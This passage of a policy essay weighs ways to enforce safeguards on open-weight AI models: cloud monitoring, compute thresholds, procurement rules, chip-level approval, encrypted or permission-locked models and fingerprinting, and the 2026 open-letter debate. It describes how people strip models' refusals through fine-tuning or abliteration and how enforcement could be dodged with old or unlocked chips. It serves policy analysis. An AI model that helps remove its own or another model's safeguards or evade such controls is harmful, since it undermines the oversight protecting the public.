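Cloud companies that rent out computers know less about what customers do with a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and finds that cloud companies can already deny service to customers who break the rules. They record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one test, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who disguise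 their work.

Even if the company could detect training perfectly, it would have to inspect a customer's code or data to tell whether the customer was teaching a model medicine or removing its refusals.

Rules based on the size of a training run would miss the removal of safeguards almost entirely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A standard estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, on a model with 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens of text, took about

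6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 800,000 times below the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls the gap a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. A customer turned away by one cloud company can also go to a company in another country.

### What buyers can require

Large customers can refuse to pay for products that use certain models. The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. The government could enforce this through its contracts, without changing the models or chips. A contractor might conceal which model it uses, but attestation would be more useful against a contractor than against a private user, because the contractor needs the government's business.

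The proposal depends on a model's country of origin, so it would not require an American model to have working safeguards. It would also do little to stop people who intend harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed model Claude, made the same objection in July 2026 to the idea of banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that people who misuse AI are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

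Buyers could instead set rules about the safeguards themselves. A health service could require suppliers to test a model's refusals after fine-tuning it, which would catch some accidental losses that developers overlook. The law can also give commercial suppliers a reason to keep safeguards. Gomes describes a revised EU directive on product liability that treats a company that substantially modifies software as a manufacturer, liable for defects even without fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so it would be unlikely to affect a hobbyist who gives away a stripped model.

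### Chips that run only approved models

A check inside the chip would be much harder to delete than one in open-source software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could confirm to outsiders how someone was using the chip without revealing private details, and could enforce rules.

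*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a strict scheme in which an outside verifier approves each computing job in advance, and the chip works only if the job has a valid signature. The paper estimates that development would take two to five years. It warns that the verifier might need substantial access to developers' algorithms, and that the restriction could be very difficult to make robust on existing chips.

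A chip lock that blocks stripped models, meaning those with their safeguards removed, would be the closest equivalent to an operating system that blocks unprotected programs. A model needs a chip every time it runs, so publishing a stripped model would no longer be enough to make it work for everyone. Each user would have to defeat the lock on their own chip or find a chip without one, which would restore much of the separation between targets that makes ASLR effective.

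Some of the parts needed for hardware enforcement already exist. Ansari writes that Nvidia fuses secret keys into its H100 chip during manufacture, and that the chip accepts only signed firmware and can attest to its state. Another proposed system would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when the chip's licence expired. Intel already uses a similar mechanism in processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

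A lock that could withstand governments or well-funded attackers is further away. Ansari cites an estimate that a full system would take 18 months to four years to develop and the new chips another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. According to Ansari, the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which the largest models require, though Nvidia planned to add this. Researchers repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from SGX, Intel's earlier system for isolating sensitive programs, or to interfere with it.

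The forum post proposes a quicker route, putting the check in the software that Nvidia supplies with its chips. That software is closed-source, so the check would be harder to remove than one in an open-source program, but it would still run on a machine that the attacker controls.

### Locked and encrypted models

A developer could also use hardware locking, which ties the model to particular secure chips. With FlexHEG, for example, the developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them. The user could have the file but would never see the weights in readable form, and so could not fine-tune or abliterate them.

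Cheng and colleagues describe permission-based release, in which the model runs on the user's computer but needs the owner's approval for every request:

1. The user's computer calculates a short code from the request and sends it to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to produce a permission that is valid only for that request.
3. The model gives a useful answer only if it receives the request together with the valid permission.

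If the code hides the content of the request, the owner can control who uses the model and how often, but cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the code reveals the content, the user loses much of the privacy of running a model locally.

Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to stop users from removing the permission check. They also propose hidden fingerprints for detecting unauthorised use.

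| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised code | Scatters the check throughout the model's calculations | A skilled attacker may still find and remove it |
| Secure hardware | Decrypts and runs the model inside a protected part of the processor | Users must trust the chipmaker, and large models are difficult to run |
| Encrypted calculation | Runs the model without decrypting it, and only the owner can read the result | Typically 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
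| Hidden fingerprints | Teach the model secret replies that reveal who is offering it without permission | Detects violations only after they happen |

Encrypted computation offers the strongest guarantee, but it is so slow that an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. Even popular small models have billions of weights, while Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only tens of millions.

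Fingerprints add almost no delay. If a host fails to report 10% of its use of a model and the owner tests the service with 50 secret questions, the chance of catching the host is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, by Cheng and colleagues' formula. A host that is caught loses a deposit. This could work against a business that offers the model to the public, but the owner cannot send test questions to a model on someone's private computer.

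A permission system must also limit how many answers each user receives. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such system can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers, because the attacker could use the answers to reconstruct what the model does. A low limit makes copying the model harder but restricts honest users.

Casper and colleagues point out that a model locked or encrypted in these ways is not open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. They discuss such releases as possible steps before full release, while the developer can still watch for problems, and expect them to be useful in niche applications at best. Locking therefore restores outside enforcement by removing most of what people want from an open-weight model. It also works only if the developer cooperates, and an attacker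 can instead use a model that its developer chose not to lock.

### The argument over attestation in chips

Gomes argues that governments should put the controls in chips and leave the weights open. If they restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people may turn to foreign providers and unofficial copies that nobody can audit. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to limits on open weights.

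The argument about access is stronger. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that customers can rent), and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Countries without these chips can still download a small model and adapt it to their own language and institutions. Restrictions on publishing weights would make such countries more dependent on foreign companies.

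Gomes proposes three initial rules for governed chips. They would require every training run above a certain size to be logged, tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying, and require regular proof that each chip was following the rules. The first rule could easily miss the removal of safeguards, for the reason Gomes gives in criticising the EU's threshold, and abliteration involves no training to log. The second could prevent removal, but people could no longer download the models it covered without approval. Stopping models stripped of their safeguards while leaving the weights open would require a stricter rule about which models a chip may run.

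Existing chips would remain outside the system for years. Gomes replies that governments phased out leaded petrol gradually and still achieved a great deal, and that controls on new chips would cover a growing share of computing power. But an attacker would have a reason to look for old chips, whereas most motorists did not seek out old cars to keep using leaded fuel. Old chips would be most useful for small models. As they wore out or became too slow, it would get harder to assemble enough of them to run the largest models.

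Some machines, including military and industrial systems, also have to work offline. Gomes suggests that their chips could check a licence locally and slow down if nobody renewed it. This would allow private use without a constant connection, but someone would still have to decide whose licences to renew.

The system would need the cooperation of very few companies, since Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them. That makes a common rule easier to introduce, but either company could block it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Nvidia therefore has little commercial reason to restrict which models its customers run. Gomes suggests giving chipmakers access to more export markets if they add the controls. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because the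 controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

The power to disable chips could also do serious harm. Gomes acknowledges that governments could use it to watch legitimate researchers, suppress competitors or cut off political opponents. Weidmann's objection to letting a few companies decide what models may say would apply even more strongly to this power, because disabling a chip could block any kind of computing. Even friendly countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

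Gomes would require several independent parties to approve any shutdown, as with the controls on some nuclear weapons. Gomes would also require public logs, expiry dates for the rules and a formal role for civil society groups. These measures address the right danger, but they are as untested as the chips. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and finds that no prototype exists. Governments would still have to agree on who holds the keys and what happens when one of them does not respond.

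### The 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became prominent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models. US officials were debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

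The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. They also argue that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model but cannot detect some failures in a closed one, and that if a few companies control all the advanced models, a failure at one could affect a large part of the economy.

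Many of the companies that could enforce safeguards on open-weight models signed the letter. They include the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub, the host Together AI, and Ollama and LM Studio, which make software for running models at home. Microsoft and Google, which made DEP and ASLR close to universal, also signed. The letter opposes bans and premature restrictions but supports protections against demonstrated harms, so signing does not rule out all enforcement. It does make these companies less likely to start refusing models voluntarily.

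Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. Critics had accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July that he had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against the large-scale use of other companies' models to train rivals, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

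Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter relies mainly on cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws. Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Each side could be right about its own example. The Hugging Face incident, in which staff used an open-weight model to investigate an attack, supports the letter's claim about cybersecurity but has little bearing on pandemics.

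Mandatory testing would be enforced before publication, while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. To be informative for open-weight models, the tests would have to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. Amodei accepts that better protection may be possible, citing research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, and says that testing should determine how risky open models are.

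David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objects that a regulator would make developers wait in long queues for approval. He also argues that China would not adopt the same constraints, which would put American companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, since it would also be at risk. Without such cooperation, an American test could delay or block a dangerous American model, but people could still download an equally capable one from abroad.
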